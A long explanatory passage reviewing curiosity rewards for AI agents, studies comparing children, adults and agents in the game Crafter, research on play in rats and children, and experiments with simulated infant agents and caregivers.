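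Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal reward for curiosity, but it can rarely be calculated exactly. The agent would have to represent every way its world might work and update the probability of each after every observation. This is easy when the agent only has to distinguish two kinds of caregiver, but a family can behave in far too many ways.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber also proposed, in 1991, rewarding the improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error:

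r = error before learning − error after learning

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher in developmental robotics, and his colleagues later developed this idea. The screen gives no reward because watching it doesn't improve anything. Over all of training, the ball gives a total reward of 0.25 and the caregiver gives 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

The reward can also put activities in a sensible order. Suppose that, early in training, each trial moves the model's probability a fifth of the way towards what happened. The infant's first push of the ball raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. The second push gains 0.058 and the third 0.037. A first attempt at pointing gains 0.054 on average. The infant should therefore push the ball twice and then switch to pointing, leaving the simplest regularity before fully mastering it.

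Progress is hard to measure. If the coin lands heads, the model's probability of heads also rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and its error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. This looks like the progress with the ball. But the model has become slightly worse, because its average error on new tosses has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. A fair measurement needs enough new observations to average out luck. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues still considered that the existing methods needed too much computation to use at scale.

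An agent can divide its experience into regions, such as "ball" and "caregiver", and track the average error in each. Oudeyer and colleagues also take the absolute value of the change in this average, so that the agent returns to things it has begun to forget. However, random fluctuations in the measured error at the screen then count as progress too.

### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards influence over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry to its next observation:

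E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

Here s is the current situation, A is the action and S′ is the next situation. I is mutual information, the number of bits that someone who saw only the outcome would learn about the action. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the available actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel.

If the infant can push the ball or leave it alone, the outcome reveals its choice, and the ball carries 1 bit. The screen carries 0 bits because the coin falls the same way whatever the infant does. If the caregiver responds, the infant must have pointed, but if she doesn't, it may still have pointed. Her responses give the most information about the infant's choice when it points about 46% of the time. She then responds 41% of the time, which makes the outcome uncertain by 0.977 bits. Her occasional failures to respond account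 for 0.214 of those bits, and the remaining 0.763 come from the infant's choice. A caregiver who responded 90% of the time whether or not the infant pointed would carry 0 bits, so empowerment depends on contingency.

An infant that estimates these numbers from experience starts at zero, because it hasn't yet seen its actions make a difference, so it needs some other reason to try pointing. Once it has learned what its actions do, the reward doesn't fade. Curiosity about the ball ends when the infant can predict it, but the ball's 1 bit of empowerment lasts as long as the ball does. The infant doesn't even have to push the ball, because the formula rewards having a choice, not using it well. The formula also treats good and bad influence alike, so a brother who cries whenever the infant pinches him provides as much empowerment as one who laughs whenever the infant tickles him.

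The table shows where each reward would send the infant. The rows for disagreement and information gain use the starting assumptions above.

| Reward | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | No preference (0.25 each) | Screen (0.25), then caregiver (0.09), then ball (0) |
| Random network distillation | Whatever looks least familiar | No preference |
| Ensemble disagreement | No preference (0.02 each) | No preference |
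| Information gain | Ball (1 bit), then caregiver (0.53), then screen (0) | No preference |
| Learning progress | Ball (0.09), then caregiver (0.054), then screen (−0.01) | No preference |
| Empowerment | No preference | Ball (1 bit), then caregiver (0.76), then screen (0) |

None of these rewards ranks the caregiver highest, either before or after learning. She is less predictable than the ball, less random than the coin, and does only one thing. If she fetched whichever of four toys the infant pointed at, still with a 90% success rate, pointing would carry at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits, well above the ball. The infant would also have four things to learn instead of one. These rewards therefore make an agent social only if the people around it offer more to learn or control than the objects do. Tests with simulated caregivers, and rewards defined directly over other agents, address this problem.

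### Adults, children and agents in the same game

Real exploration is difficult to measure, so it is hard to find out which of these quantities people seek. To get around this, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, had adults, children and AI agents play Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Players look for food and water, fight monsters, collect materials and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. When a player dies, the game restarts in a new random world.

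The study analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. They watched a short video about the controller and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. The children took more than 1,300 actions on average and the adults more than 2,700. Lidayan and colleagues also trained three groups of 13 agents, each group with its own reward, for a million steps per agent. Two of the rewards were intrinsic: APT encouraged a wide variety of situations, and NovelD encouraged information gain, using random network distillation to detect novelty. The third group received an extrinsic reward for the game's achievements, such as making a tool. A fourth group acted at random.

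The researchers then measured three quantities in everybody's play. Entropy measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different situations:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time in situation s. A player who never leaves one situation scores 0, and one who divides time equally among four scores log 4, or about 1.39. For information gain, they used a count in which N trials of an action in a given situation are worth log(1 + N). The first trial adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth only 0.10. They calculated empowerment with the formula above, from the effects each player had actually experienced, and added it up over all situations.

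Adults explored the most, outscoring both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures of exploration and every kind of trained agent on entropy, information gain and empowerment. The children did about as well as the NovelD agents, except that they covered more of the map. All three quantities correlated with more achievements among adults, but only entropy and empowerment did among children. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try as many things as adults but choose more actions that have no effect.

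The APT agents had a reward based on entropy but still scored lower on entropy than the other trained agents, probably because of something similar to the noisy TV problem. Their reward covered everything in view, including the exact positions of trees, so an agent could earn it by seeing new arrangements of trees without ever making an axe. The researchers' measure of entropy covered what the player was facing, carrying and gaining.

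The timing also differed, with entropy rising quickly and then levelling off while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues propose rewarding variety early in exploration and control later. Nobody has tested this proposal in the study's agents, and no agent in the study was trained on empowerment because calculating it takes too much computation at that scale.

The link between empowerment and exploration is also weaker evidence about motives than it first appears. A player who makes a pickaxe can do things that others can't, so progress raises empowerment whatever the player wanted. Summing empowerment over the situations a player visits has a similar effect, because players who visit more situations get a higher total. The result for information gain is fragile too. An earlier version of the work, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan,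 Du and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant correlation with human exploration, whereas the later version finds one among adults.

The earlier version also reports that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. That gap reflects more than the quality of human curiosity, because the agents started with no prior experience, while every participant had years of experience with the world and most had played video games.

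Goals may matter as much as any of these quantities. Among ten children who talked to themselves often enough while playing to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as needing meat, reached more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.80). Asking questions aloud showed no such link. The sample is very small, and keen players may simply talk more about their goals.

### Adding curiosity to a language model

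Curiosity may help an agent learn language. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a virtual robot at the research institute OIST learned language about twice as fast when researchers gave it curiosity. A pretrained language model already has language, and its knowledge of balls and people changes what a curiosity reward would do. Suppose such a model gives the ball a 0.95 probability of rolling back but still gives this particular caregiver 0.5. Its error for the ball starts at 0.05² = 0.0025, so it has hardly any progress left to make there, compared with 0.16 for the caregiver. A reward for learning progress would now send the agent to the caregiver first.

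But knowledge doesn't guarantee efficient exploration. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports a test in which adults and language models chose their own experiments to find out which objects activate a detector. Sometimes one object was enough, and sometimes the detector needed several together. Some models worked out the rule almost as accurately as people did, but they often explored less efficiently.

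Developers often try to make a model explore by making its output more varied, for example by raising its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber (2026), argue that this is only random variation. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions during the interaction, chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keeps the improvement after the context window is gone. For open-ended curiosity, it must also choose its own questions.

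In the infant's room, a higher sampling temperature might make a language-model agent wave, sing and stand on the ball, but it wouldn't make the agent point again to find out how reliable the caregiver is. Amayuelas and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that reward a model for answers to which it assigns a low probability. Those methods measure variety in the model's own words, not what it has learned about its surroundings.

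The obvious objection is that language models do learn within a conversation. After reading that the caregiver responded to nine of ten attempts, a model can predict the next response well. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the conditions on predicting and improving, but they reply that the improvement doesn't determine what the agent does next and is lost with the context. Saved notes can preserve the improvement, as the island agents' files did, so the main dispute is about how the agent chooses its actions. The paper proposes a test for this. Among actions that are equally useful for a task, a curious agent should choose the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the researchers switch off the curiosity signal. The test makes the disagreement more than a matter of definition, although the paper doesn't run it on any model.

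Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether learning from context could make learning progress cheap to measure. They trained a network to predict sequences from many example worlds and then froze its weights. A separate policy chose what to try, with a reward for each observation of

r = Σ [log ρ(later observation | full history) − log ρ(later observation | history without this one)]

where ρ is the frozen network's probability and the sum runs over everything that came later in the episode. In other words, the method hides one observation and checks how much worse the later predictions become. Hiding one successful attempt at pointing makes later responses harder to predict. Hiding one toss of a coin already known to be fair makes no difference.

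The method worked in three settings where each trial starts afresh, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In ordinary Mastermind, a reward for surprise did just as well. Elmoznino and colleagues then added their own version of the noisy TV problem. They chose one colour per game and randomly replaced it in the player's guesses before calculating the feedback. With this change, the policy trained on surprise did worse than random guessing, while the policy rewarded for improved predictions still performed well.

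They also proved that in worlds where one moment affects the next, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can measure information gain correctly in every case. If the infant sees the ball roll under the sofa, the next few seconds become easier to predict because the infant knows where the ball is, even without learning anything about how balls behave. The formula counts both kinds of knowledge. This problem is common in social life, where a brother who was angry a minute ago is probably still angry. The networks in these experiments were also trained on artificial tasks suited to the method, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so the results from Mastermind may not hold in a simulated family.

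*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a curiosity reward to gather experience for a small language model without changing the model's weights. In its text-based game, water makes seeds grow, and grown plants feed baby animals. The language model predicts what will happen after each action, using a list of written hypotheses about the game. A second copy of the model proposes new hypotheses, and the program tends to keep those that lead the first copy to assign higher probability to recent events. A small separate network chooses the actions and receives the curiosity reward.

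Levy and colleagues compared three rewards, using a score on which 1 is the best possible and 0 means the hypotheses didn't help. For predicting how to grow a plant, rewarding prediction error scored 0.62, compared with 0.34 for random actions. Rewarding learning progress, measured event by event, scored −0.07, because the agent spent most of its time moving onto objects. Averaging progress over six types of event that the researchers designed raised the score to 0.42.

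Prediction error was the more successful reward, despite its worse theoretical reputation. The game contained nothing like the coin screen, and its more complicated events had longer descriptions, to which a language model tends to assign lower probability. Rewarding prediction error therefore led the agent to the events most worth studying. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex environments.

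The curiosity reward led the model to the right experiences, but what it learned from them depended on the game's wording. With prediction error as the reward and written hypotheses to draw on, the model included the correct result of watering a seed in its top three predictions 74% of the time, up from 0% without hypotheses. When Levy and colleagues reworded the game's descriptions, the figure went back to 0%. Many of the hypotheses were copied examples of events rather than general rules. Training the model's weights on the same events gave perfect results in the original game, but its accuracy on seeds was only 7% after the rewording.

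## What is play, and what does it do for children and young animals?

Curiosity explains why a child investigates a new toy, but not why she keeps inventing games with it once she knows how it works. Young animals also spend a lot of time chasing and wrestling each other with no obvious result. Some researchers think this play teaches social skills. The best evidence comes from rats, and the evidence about children's pretend play is much weaker.

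### How to recognise play

People usually decide that a dog is playing because it seems to feel the way they do when they play, but this doesn't help with a turtle or a fish. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, proposes five criteria for identifying play. A behaviour counts as play only if it meets all five in at least one respect.

*The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* (Pellis, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical play fight between young rats. One rat approaches another from behind and reaches for the nape of its neck. The other twists round to face it, falls over under the attack and rolls onto its back. From there it goes for the attacker's nape, and the attacker holds it off with a hind foot. Eventually the rat underneath pushes free, gets up and lunges. A rat that reaches the nape nuzzles it with its snout. In a serious fight,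 rats bite, and they aim for the flanks and rump instead of the nape.

| Burghardt's criterion | Play-fighting in young rats |
|---|---|
| The behaviour doesn't fully serve its usual function | Nuzzling the nape belongs to adult mating, but these rats are too young to mate |
| It is voluntary or rewarding | Rats will work to reach a playmate |
| Its form or timing differs from the serious version | It begins in the third week of life, and the rats swap roles |
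| The animal repeats it, but not rigidly | The rats vary how they attack and defend |
| The animal is fed, healthy and free from severe stress | Laboratory rats play in enclosures they have got used to |

These criteria cover more than most people would expect. Burghardt describes a young Komodo dragon at a zoo in Washington that grabbed old shoes and shook them like a dog with a slipper, without trying to eat them. He also counts doodling, gourmet cooking and a baby's first attempts at walking as play. None of the criteria requires the animal to feel that it is having fun, so researchers can ask whether machines meet similar ones, as Cloos and colleagues did. But Pellis and Pellis point out in *Play Behavior* that someone still has to judge how much stress is too much and how small the immediate function has to be.

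Burghardt divides animal play into three kinds, which often overlap. Locomotor play includes running, leaping and swinging; object play includes carrying, dropping and biting things; and social play includes chasing and wrestling. Two dogs play-fighting over a stick are doing all three. Children add pretend play, in which an empty cup holds tea or a child becomes a monster. Pretending has its own rules. For example, preschoolers who spill imaginary tea will mop it up exactly where it spilled.

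### Exploration asks what a thing does

The psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished between exploration, when a child seems to be trying to find out what an object does, and play, when she seems to be trying to find out what she can do with it. A baby may explore a saucepan by turning it over and tapping the bottom, then play with it a few minutes later by wearing it as a hat.

Much of what psychologists call exploratory play is closer to exploration. Schulz and Bonawitz, in *Serious fun*, tested whether preschoolers are drawn to a toy they don't fully understand. They showed 64 children, averaging just under five years old, a red box with two levers. When the child and the experimenter pressed both levers at once, a duck and a straw puppet popped up in the middle. Sixteen of the children saw the levers pressed only together, three times, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. The other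 48 saw each lever work by itself at least once. The experimenter then put out a new yellow box with a single lever and left the child alone with both boxes for a minute.

Children usually prefer a new toy. In two of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately, the children spent longer with the new yellow box, and in the third they divided their time about equally. The children with the unsolved puzzle spent longer with the old red box. Twelve of those 16 children also pressed each lever separately, which they needed to do to find out what each one worked. If a child knows that one lever works the duck and the other works the puppet, but has no idea which is which, pressing one lever alone gives her 1 bit of information, the same as the infant's first push of the ball in the earlier example.

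Schulz and Bonawitz used three comparison groups to rule out simpler explanations. One group saw the duck and the puppet as often as the puzzled children did, another had the same number of trials, and the third never pressed a lever alone before the free play. The puzzled children still spent more time with the red box than any of these groups. But the study didn't test whether the children learned how the box worked, and most of them were visitors to a science museum, who may be unusually keen to experiment.

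### Children make things harder for themselves

Children also play games such as hopscotch, which curiosity about a puzzle doesn't explain. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, argue that children at play deliberately take on extra effort that they avoid when they just want to get something done. In one experiment, a box of stickers stood in the middle of a room, surrounded by a spiral path of coloured dots. An experimenter asked some children to help by fetching the stickers and asked others to play a game of getting them. All 19 children who were helping went straight to the box. Of the 19 who were playing, 12 took a detour or made the trip harder in some other way. One went round the spiral five times and put the stickers back partway through so that she could go round again.

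A second task used pencils, some in a cup on a low table and others stuck high on a wall. Across both tasks, 66% of the children chose a needlessly difficult method when playing, compared with 18% when helping. Those who wanted a pencil from the wall still reached straight up for it, and all but one of those who took the spiral stayed on it. Chu and Schulz call this "conditionally rational", because the children chose a harder method than necessary but carried it out efficiently.

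In the next experiments, children had to search for something. In one task, a child needed a ball for a toy ramp, and the ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve. A child who starts with the single drawer opens 4.25 drawers on average, while one who starts with the twelve opens 9.75. In a similar task, children looked for a musical button on either a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Only 9 of 40 four- and five-year-olds started with the larger set when they needed the ball or the music for something, but 24 of 40 chose it when the experimenter offered a game of hide-and-seek. In a repeat with 40 other children, the numbers were 10 and 30. Most of the children who picked the larger set for the game could say that the smaller one was easier.

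The hide-and-seek result is less surprising than the sticker result, because hiding a ball in the only drawer is hardly a game. Chu and Schulz also note that the experimenters used the word "play", so the results may partly show what children think the word means. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set whether or not they were playing, perhaps because they didn't yet understand that it would take longer to search.

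Even so, a reward for learning progress would not easily explain the child on the spiral, who had little left to learn about it by the fifth lap. Chu and Schulz suggest that inventing problems is rewarding because it makes people think of plans they would otherwise never consider. If children explored only where they expected to learn something, they would miss whatever they didn't know to look for. Their suggestion would also fit Lidayan and colleagues' finding that children who voiced more goals achieved more in Crafter. But the experiments show only that children choose needless obstacles. They didn't measure whether the obstacles led to better ideas later.

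### Rats that have company but cannot play

Researchers can study whether play builds social competence by preventing young animals from playing and testing them as adults. With rats, they usually keep a juvenile alone for a few weeks. Many such experiments have found lasting problems with social behaviour, sexual behaviour and anxiety. But an isolated rat loses all company as well as play, and isolation is stressful in itself.

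Researchers have used two kinds of housing to separate these causes. In one, described in *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, Bell and colleagues housed juvenile rats with one or three siblings, or with one or three adults. Adult rats make poor playmates, so the juveniles housed with them had company but little play. Playing with other juveniles affected the development of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps rats coordinate their actions with a partner.

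The other design separates rats with a barrier. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues, 2023) used a clear plastic wall with 98 small holes to divide a cage down the middle, with one rat on each side. The rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other but couldn't wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and a third group lived in ordinary pairs. The separation lasted from day 26 to day 40 after birth in one version and from day 21 to day 45 in another. All the rats then returned to normal group housing, and the researchers tested them over the following weeks and months.

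Male rats that could not play had lasting difficulty with sex. After the longer separation, about 40% of them did not ejaculate in either of two tests with a receptive female, compared with 12.5% of males from ordinary pairs. The proportion was about the same for rats separated by a barrier as for rats kept alone, so company without play did not protect them. This is good evidence that play itself matters, although the barrier also prevented grooming and left each rat with half a cage.

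Play deprivation clearly increased aggression only in the isolated males. The increase in the barrier males fell just short of statistical significance, though Marquardt and colleagues conclude that play deprivation makes males more aggressive. Males kept behind the barrier for the shorter period were unusually eager for company as adults, but those kept there longer were not. Females showed none of these lasting effects on sexual behaviour or sociability, and the researchers didn't test their aggression. Deprivation didn't affect either sex's anxiety, memory for objects or ability to recognise another rat.

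In a separate test, rats had to free a cagemate from a box where cold water dripped on the trapped rat. For the first six days, rats still living behind a barrier took longer than rats in ordinary pairs, but then they caught up. Each group had only four or five rats, so this is weak evidence that play makes rats more helpful. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* also reports only modest effects from three weeks of isolation at the age when rats play most.

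### Taking turns, holding back and losing control

Rats aim at different parts of the body in play-fights and real fights, so the idea that play-fighting trains animals to fight doesn't explain their play well. Marquardt and colleagues add that if play were simple practice for fighting, rats deprived of it should have become less aggressive, but they did not.

Play-fighting may let rats practise dealing with a partner. It is a competition that both animals have to keep enjoyable. A rat that has pinned its partner often gives up the advantage, and the two swap roles. If one always wins or plays too roughly, the other may stop playing or fight back in earnest. So each rat has to notice how its partner responds, decide whether a hard push was an accident or an attack, and hold back when necessary. A male that has never practised this may misread the signals that normally calm a confrontation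 or lead to mating.

Brain studies fit this account. Rats without a cortex can still make all the movements of play fighting, but rats need the prefrontal cortex to adjust their play to who the partner is and what it does. *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting* reports that how evenly juveniles take turns seems to influence their social skills and the branching of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex. Too little or too much play may make the fights more one-sided, so the amount of play matters less than how balanced it is.

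Play also lets an animal practise recovering from surprise. Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014) argue in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* that a juvenile on its back during play has lost control of what happens next, but is enjoying itself and has little at stake. Repeating this many times may teach it to stay calm and respond flexibly to unexpected events later in life.

Children have to keep their playmates interested too. *Seeking Balance in Motion* describes young children adding surprising twists to a story so that the game can continue or more children can join in. *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development* reports that two-year-olds who were friendlier while playing with an unfamiliar child were more motivated to cooperate in a new task afterwards. But friendly children would probably cooperate more anyway, so this doesn't show that playing made them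 more cooperative, and it would be unethical to separate children from their playmates for a month to find out.

### The dispute over pretend play

*The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, a 2013 review by the psychologist Angeline Lillard and colleagues, found only weak evidence that pretending helps children develop social skills. The idea is plausible because a child playing a shopkeeper has to imagine what a shopkeeper wants and knows. The review compared three explanations for why children who pretend more might also have better skills. Pretending might be essential to developing them. It might be one of several routes, so that hearing stories or talking with adults would work as well. Or it might contribute nothing, and something else, such as attentive parents, might produce both the pretending and the skills.

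For social skills and self-control, Lillard and colleagues concluded that the evidence suggested pretending isn't essential, but didn't show which of the other two explanations was right. For language and emotion regulation, they found the evidence consistent with all three. Some positive results came from studies whose experimenters knew which children had received play training, and these results disappeared when other researchers repeated the work with experimenters who didn't know.

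Deena Weisberg, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff replied that criticising studies individually misses the wider pattern, because benefits from play appear across different methods and settings. This is a fair point if the studies have different weaknesses, but studies that share a weakness can all be wrong in the same direction. Thalia Goldstein and Matthew Lerner later ran a more informative randomised trial, which assigned 97 four-year-olds from low-income families to dramatic pretend games or comparison activities and measured several social and emotional skills. The pretend games improved only the children's control of their emotions, a much narrower benefit than those usually claimed for pretend play.

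### The drive to play and what different animals gain from it

Young rats play without being taught or rewarded. Play-fighting appears at about 17 days of age, and the full set of tactics develops over the next ten days or so, with little influence from how the rat was raised. Rats deprived of play then play more, so the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp kept young rats alone for a while before pairing them in his experiments. Marquardt and colleagues also saw more play after a week of separation. Isolated females played more than twice as much as females separated from other rats only by a barrier, while the two groups of males differed little. Company may therefore partly satisfy a female's drive to play, although the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

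Most animals have no drive to play. Pellis and colleagues' 2014 review reports play in only five of about thirty major animal groups, and even some rodents don't play-fight. The benefits also vary among animals that play. Young marmots that play more are more likely to become dominant later, and bear cubs that play more are more likely to survive until weaning. But detailed studies of wild meerkats looked for these and other benefits and found none. *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats* reports that the findings on play and the prefrontal cortex extend to two other rodent species, but that is still limited evidence for conclusions about children.

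*Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, notes that researchers also disagree about whether the different kinds of play evolved separately and serve different functions. The rat experiments support Byrnes's point that play needs a drive as well as playmates, but they can't show what an agent would gain from stacking blocks or pretending to pour tea.

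## What does a curious agent learn from a simulated caregiver?

A curious agent can learn to start games with a simulated caregiver and to predict what happens in them, without being rewarded for being sociable. How often it plays depends heavily on its curiosity reward. In the virtual room that Doyle and colleagues built, simulated infants with one reward started a game in 91% of episodes, while those with another did so in 14%, less often than infants acting at random. Two members of that team, Nick Haber and Daniel Yamins, had earlier helped build simpler worlds, one containing only objects and another in which the agent could only watch.

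### A room with only objects

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) puts an agent in a 10-by-10-metre room with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. The agent is a sphere with a camera. It can move, turn, and push or twist any visible object within 2 metres. Its world model takes the images from before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took. The agent has no extrinsic reward and looks for actions that its world model will predict incorrectly.

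To find them, it uses another network, the self-model, which predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next several steps after each possible action. The agent adds up the predicted errors and chooses action a with a probability of

π(a) ∝ exp(β σ(a))

where σ(a) is the total predicted error, β is a fixed number that sets how strongly the agent favours large errors, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is 1 and the self-model predicts a total error of 3 for pushing a cone and 1 for crossing an empty floor, the agent is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to push the cone. Because the self-model looks several steps ahead, it can also predict larger errors for turning round to search for an object that is out of view.

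The agents developed in stages. At first they mostly moved around, and the world model's error fell as it learned how the agent's movements changed the view. Then the error rose again because the agents had discovered objects, which are harder to predict. Haber and colleagues found that a curious agent had an object in view and within reach in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects in the room, some agents later gathered both and played with them together, but only if the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead instead of 5.

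This experience also improved the agents' vision. Using the networks' internal features, the researchers identified the 16 shapes with 28.5% accuracy for curious agents and 12.3% for random ones, compared with about 6% for guessing.

However, an agent that seeks errors can get stuck. If it presses an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move no matter how hard the agent presses, so the world model can't learn to infer the force from the images. Haber and colleagues also tried predicting learned features, the remedy Pathak and colleagues had proposed, but they couldn't tell whether it fully solved the problem. Agents using this remedy had an object within reach in only 12.8% of frames. The researchers suggested rewarding learning progress and adding other animate agents to the room.

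### Watching spheres play peekaboo

In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) fixed the agent in the centre of a room, where it could only stay still or turn left or right by one of four angles. Each quarter of the room contained plain spheres that behaved differently. In one quarter a sphere stayed still, in another it went back and forth, and in a third it moved at random. The fourth contained an animate behaviour, such as one sphere chasing or copying another. In peekaboo, another animate behaviour, a sphere hid behind an object when the agent stared at it, peeked out if the agent kept staring, and came back into the open when the agent looked away.

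The agent's reward was a form of learning progress, the error of an old model minus that of the new one, which is the agent's current world model. The old model's weights are a running average of past versions, and after each update they change to

θ_old ← 0.9995 θ_old + 0.0005 θ_new

A past version's influence therefore halves after about 1,400 updates. The average smooths out some of the random variation that makes progress hard to measure, and the computer has to store only two models.

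Agents with this reward spent much more time watching the animate spheres than agents with other rewards, and lost interest once they could predict the spheres well. Kim and colleagues then tested eight versions of a harder room with three random spheres and one animate behaviour. Agents rewarded for prediction error fixated on the random spheres in all eight versions, those rewarded for ensemble disagreement in seven, and those rewarded for novelty in four. In the coin screen example, the networks in an ensemble eventually agree that the coin is fair, but the three networks in this study never settled on a shared prediction for the random spheres.

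The running average was important. When the researchers instead compared the new model with the version from one update earlier, the two were often too similar to give a useful reward, and in seven of eight cases the agent had no clear preference for any sphere.

Choosing what to watch also affected what the agents learned. Each agent's world model was scored by the inverse of its final error. In the harder room, agents with the running-average reward scored 13.8 times as high, on average, as agents that turned at random, while agents with the novelty reward scored 0.85 times as high. Kim and colleagues based their error bars on the best five of ten runs, so the results may look more consistent than they were.

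Chasing attracted the agent because it was complicated but learnable, so the preference for animate spheres may not be social. An intricate machine might have attracted it just as much. The researchers also gave the agent the spheres' exact positions and told its world model which spheres influenced each other, things a baby has to work out from what it sees.

### Pointing starts a game

Doyle and colleagues built a room in Unity, a game engine, and gave their infant agent arms and a caregiver that responds to what it points at. The infant has the 13 actions already described and receives no extrinsic reward. Pointing at the pink ball makes the caregiver roll it to the infant. Pointing at the caregiver starts a game of hide and seek, in which the caregiver walks to a spot behind the infant, waits for the infant to look, and then moves to another spot behind it. Pointing at the green ball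 starts a chase, in which the caregiver keeps fetching the ball and throwing it so that it bounces around the room.

The researchers tested five intrinsic rewards, with three runs of each, and compared them with random actions. The table gives the average percentage of episodes in which each game began. One version of learning progress compares the current world model with a single earlier version, and the other compares it with Kim and colleagues' running average.

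| Reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% |
| Prediction error | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% |
| Random network distillation | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% |
| Learning progress (earlier version) | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% |
| Learning progress (running average) | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% |

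The infant that acts at random does surprisingly well because an episode lasts 2,000 steps, which gives it many chances to hold an arm straight for five steps by accident. It hardly leaves its starting place, so it mostly points at whatever is in front of it. Infants rewarded for disagreement or novelty use almost the whole room. On a scale where 100 means spending equal time everywhere, they score 93 and 87 respectively, compared with 5 for the random infant.

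Until a game starts, the caregiver stands and watches, and the balls lie still unless the infant bumps into them. When the infant points by accident, a game starts, and the infant sees movement it hasn't seen before. The curiosity reward rises over the following steps, so reinforcement learning makes the infant more likely to point again.

The infant rewarded for prediction error spent most of the rolling game batting the ball between its own arms instead of playing with the caregiver. Each bounce depends on the exact speed and angle at which the ball meets a moving arm. If the world model gets the direction wrong by 2 degrees, its prediction is off by about 3.5 centimetres after the ball travels a metre, and the error grows with each further bounce. The predictions therefore stayed poor, which kept the reward high, even though the world model had trained on this infant's own experience.

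Doyle and colleagues call this an instance of the white noise problem, also called the noisy TV problem. The ball follows the game engine's physics, so it isn't random like a coin toss, but this world model couldn't learn to predict it accurately. A game began in 73% of this infant's episodes, but the infant mainly used the caregiver to get the ball.

The running-average reward worked best in Kim and colleagues' room but came last in this one, probably because the rooms differ. Kim's chasing spheres moved regardless of what the agent did, so the agent only had to notice which of its predictions were improving. Doyle's caregiver does nothing until the infant points, and the infant can't improve its predictions of a game it has never seen. Rewards for novelty and disagreement encourage the infant to try unusual positions, including pointing, and this room had no randomly moving sphere to distract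 it.

Infants that played more often usually had better world models. Doyle and colleagues took 2,000 short stretches of experience from each infant and tested how well the other infants' world models predicted them. Infants rewarded for disagreement or novelty had significantly lower errors than those that acted randomly or were rewarded for prediction error or running-average progress. But infants with the other learning-progress reward also did well, even though they started fewer than half as many games.

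The researchers suggested that social behaviour might not require a world model, because the novelty reward succeeded and doesn't depend on one. Their experiment can't establish this, because every infant's policy received the world model's internal state as input. Their broader conclusion, that basic social interaction can arise without a social reward, does hold in this room. But the room made such interaction easy, because it had only three things to point at and each of them started a game.

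### When the caregiver rarely responds

In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded. At the start of each episode, the software randomly set whether the caregiver would respond to pointing during that episode. The chance of a responsive caregiver was fixed for each infant at 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%. All the infants had the disagreement reward and trained for 10 million steps, or 5,000 episodes. An infant at the lowest setting could expect a responsive caregiver in about 50 episodes, and one at the highest in about 4,950.

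Infants with attentive caregivers became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in the lively situations such caregivers create. They were slightly worse at predicting them in the quieter experiences of infants whose caregivers rarely responded. Those infants explored their own bodies more and moved less predictably than infants with attentive caregivers.

This experiment does not separate the effect of responsiveness from that of activity. An unresponsive caregiver ignores the infant and stands still for the whole episode, so infants with unresponsive caregivers saw much less happen. A fairer comparison would include a caregiver that plays as often as the responsive one but starts its games at times unrelated to the infant's pointing.

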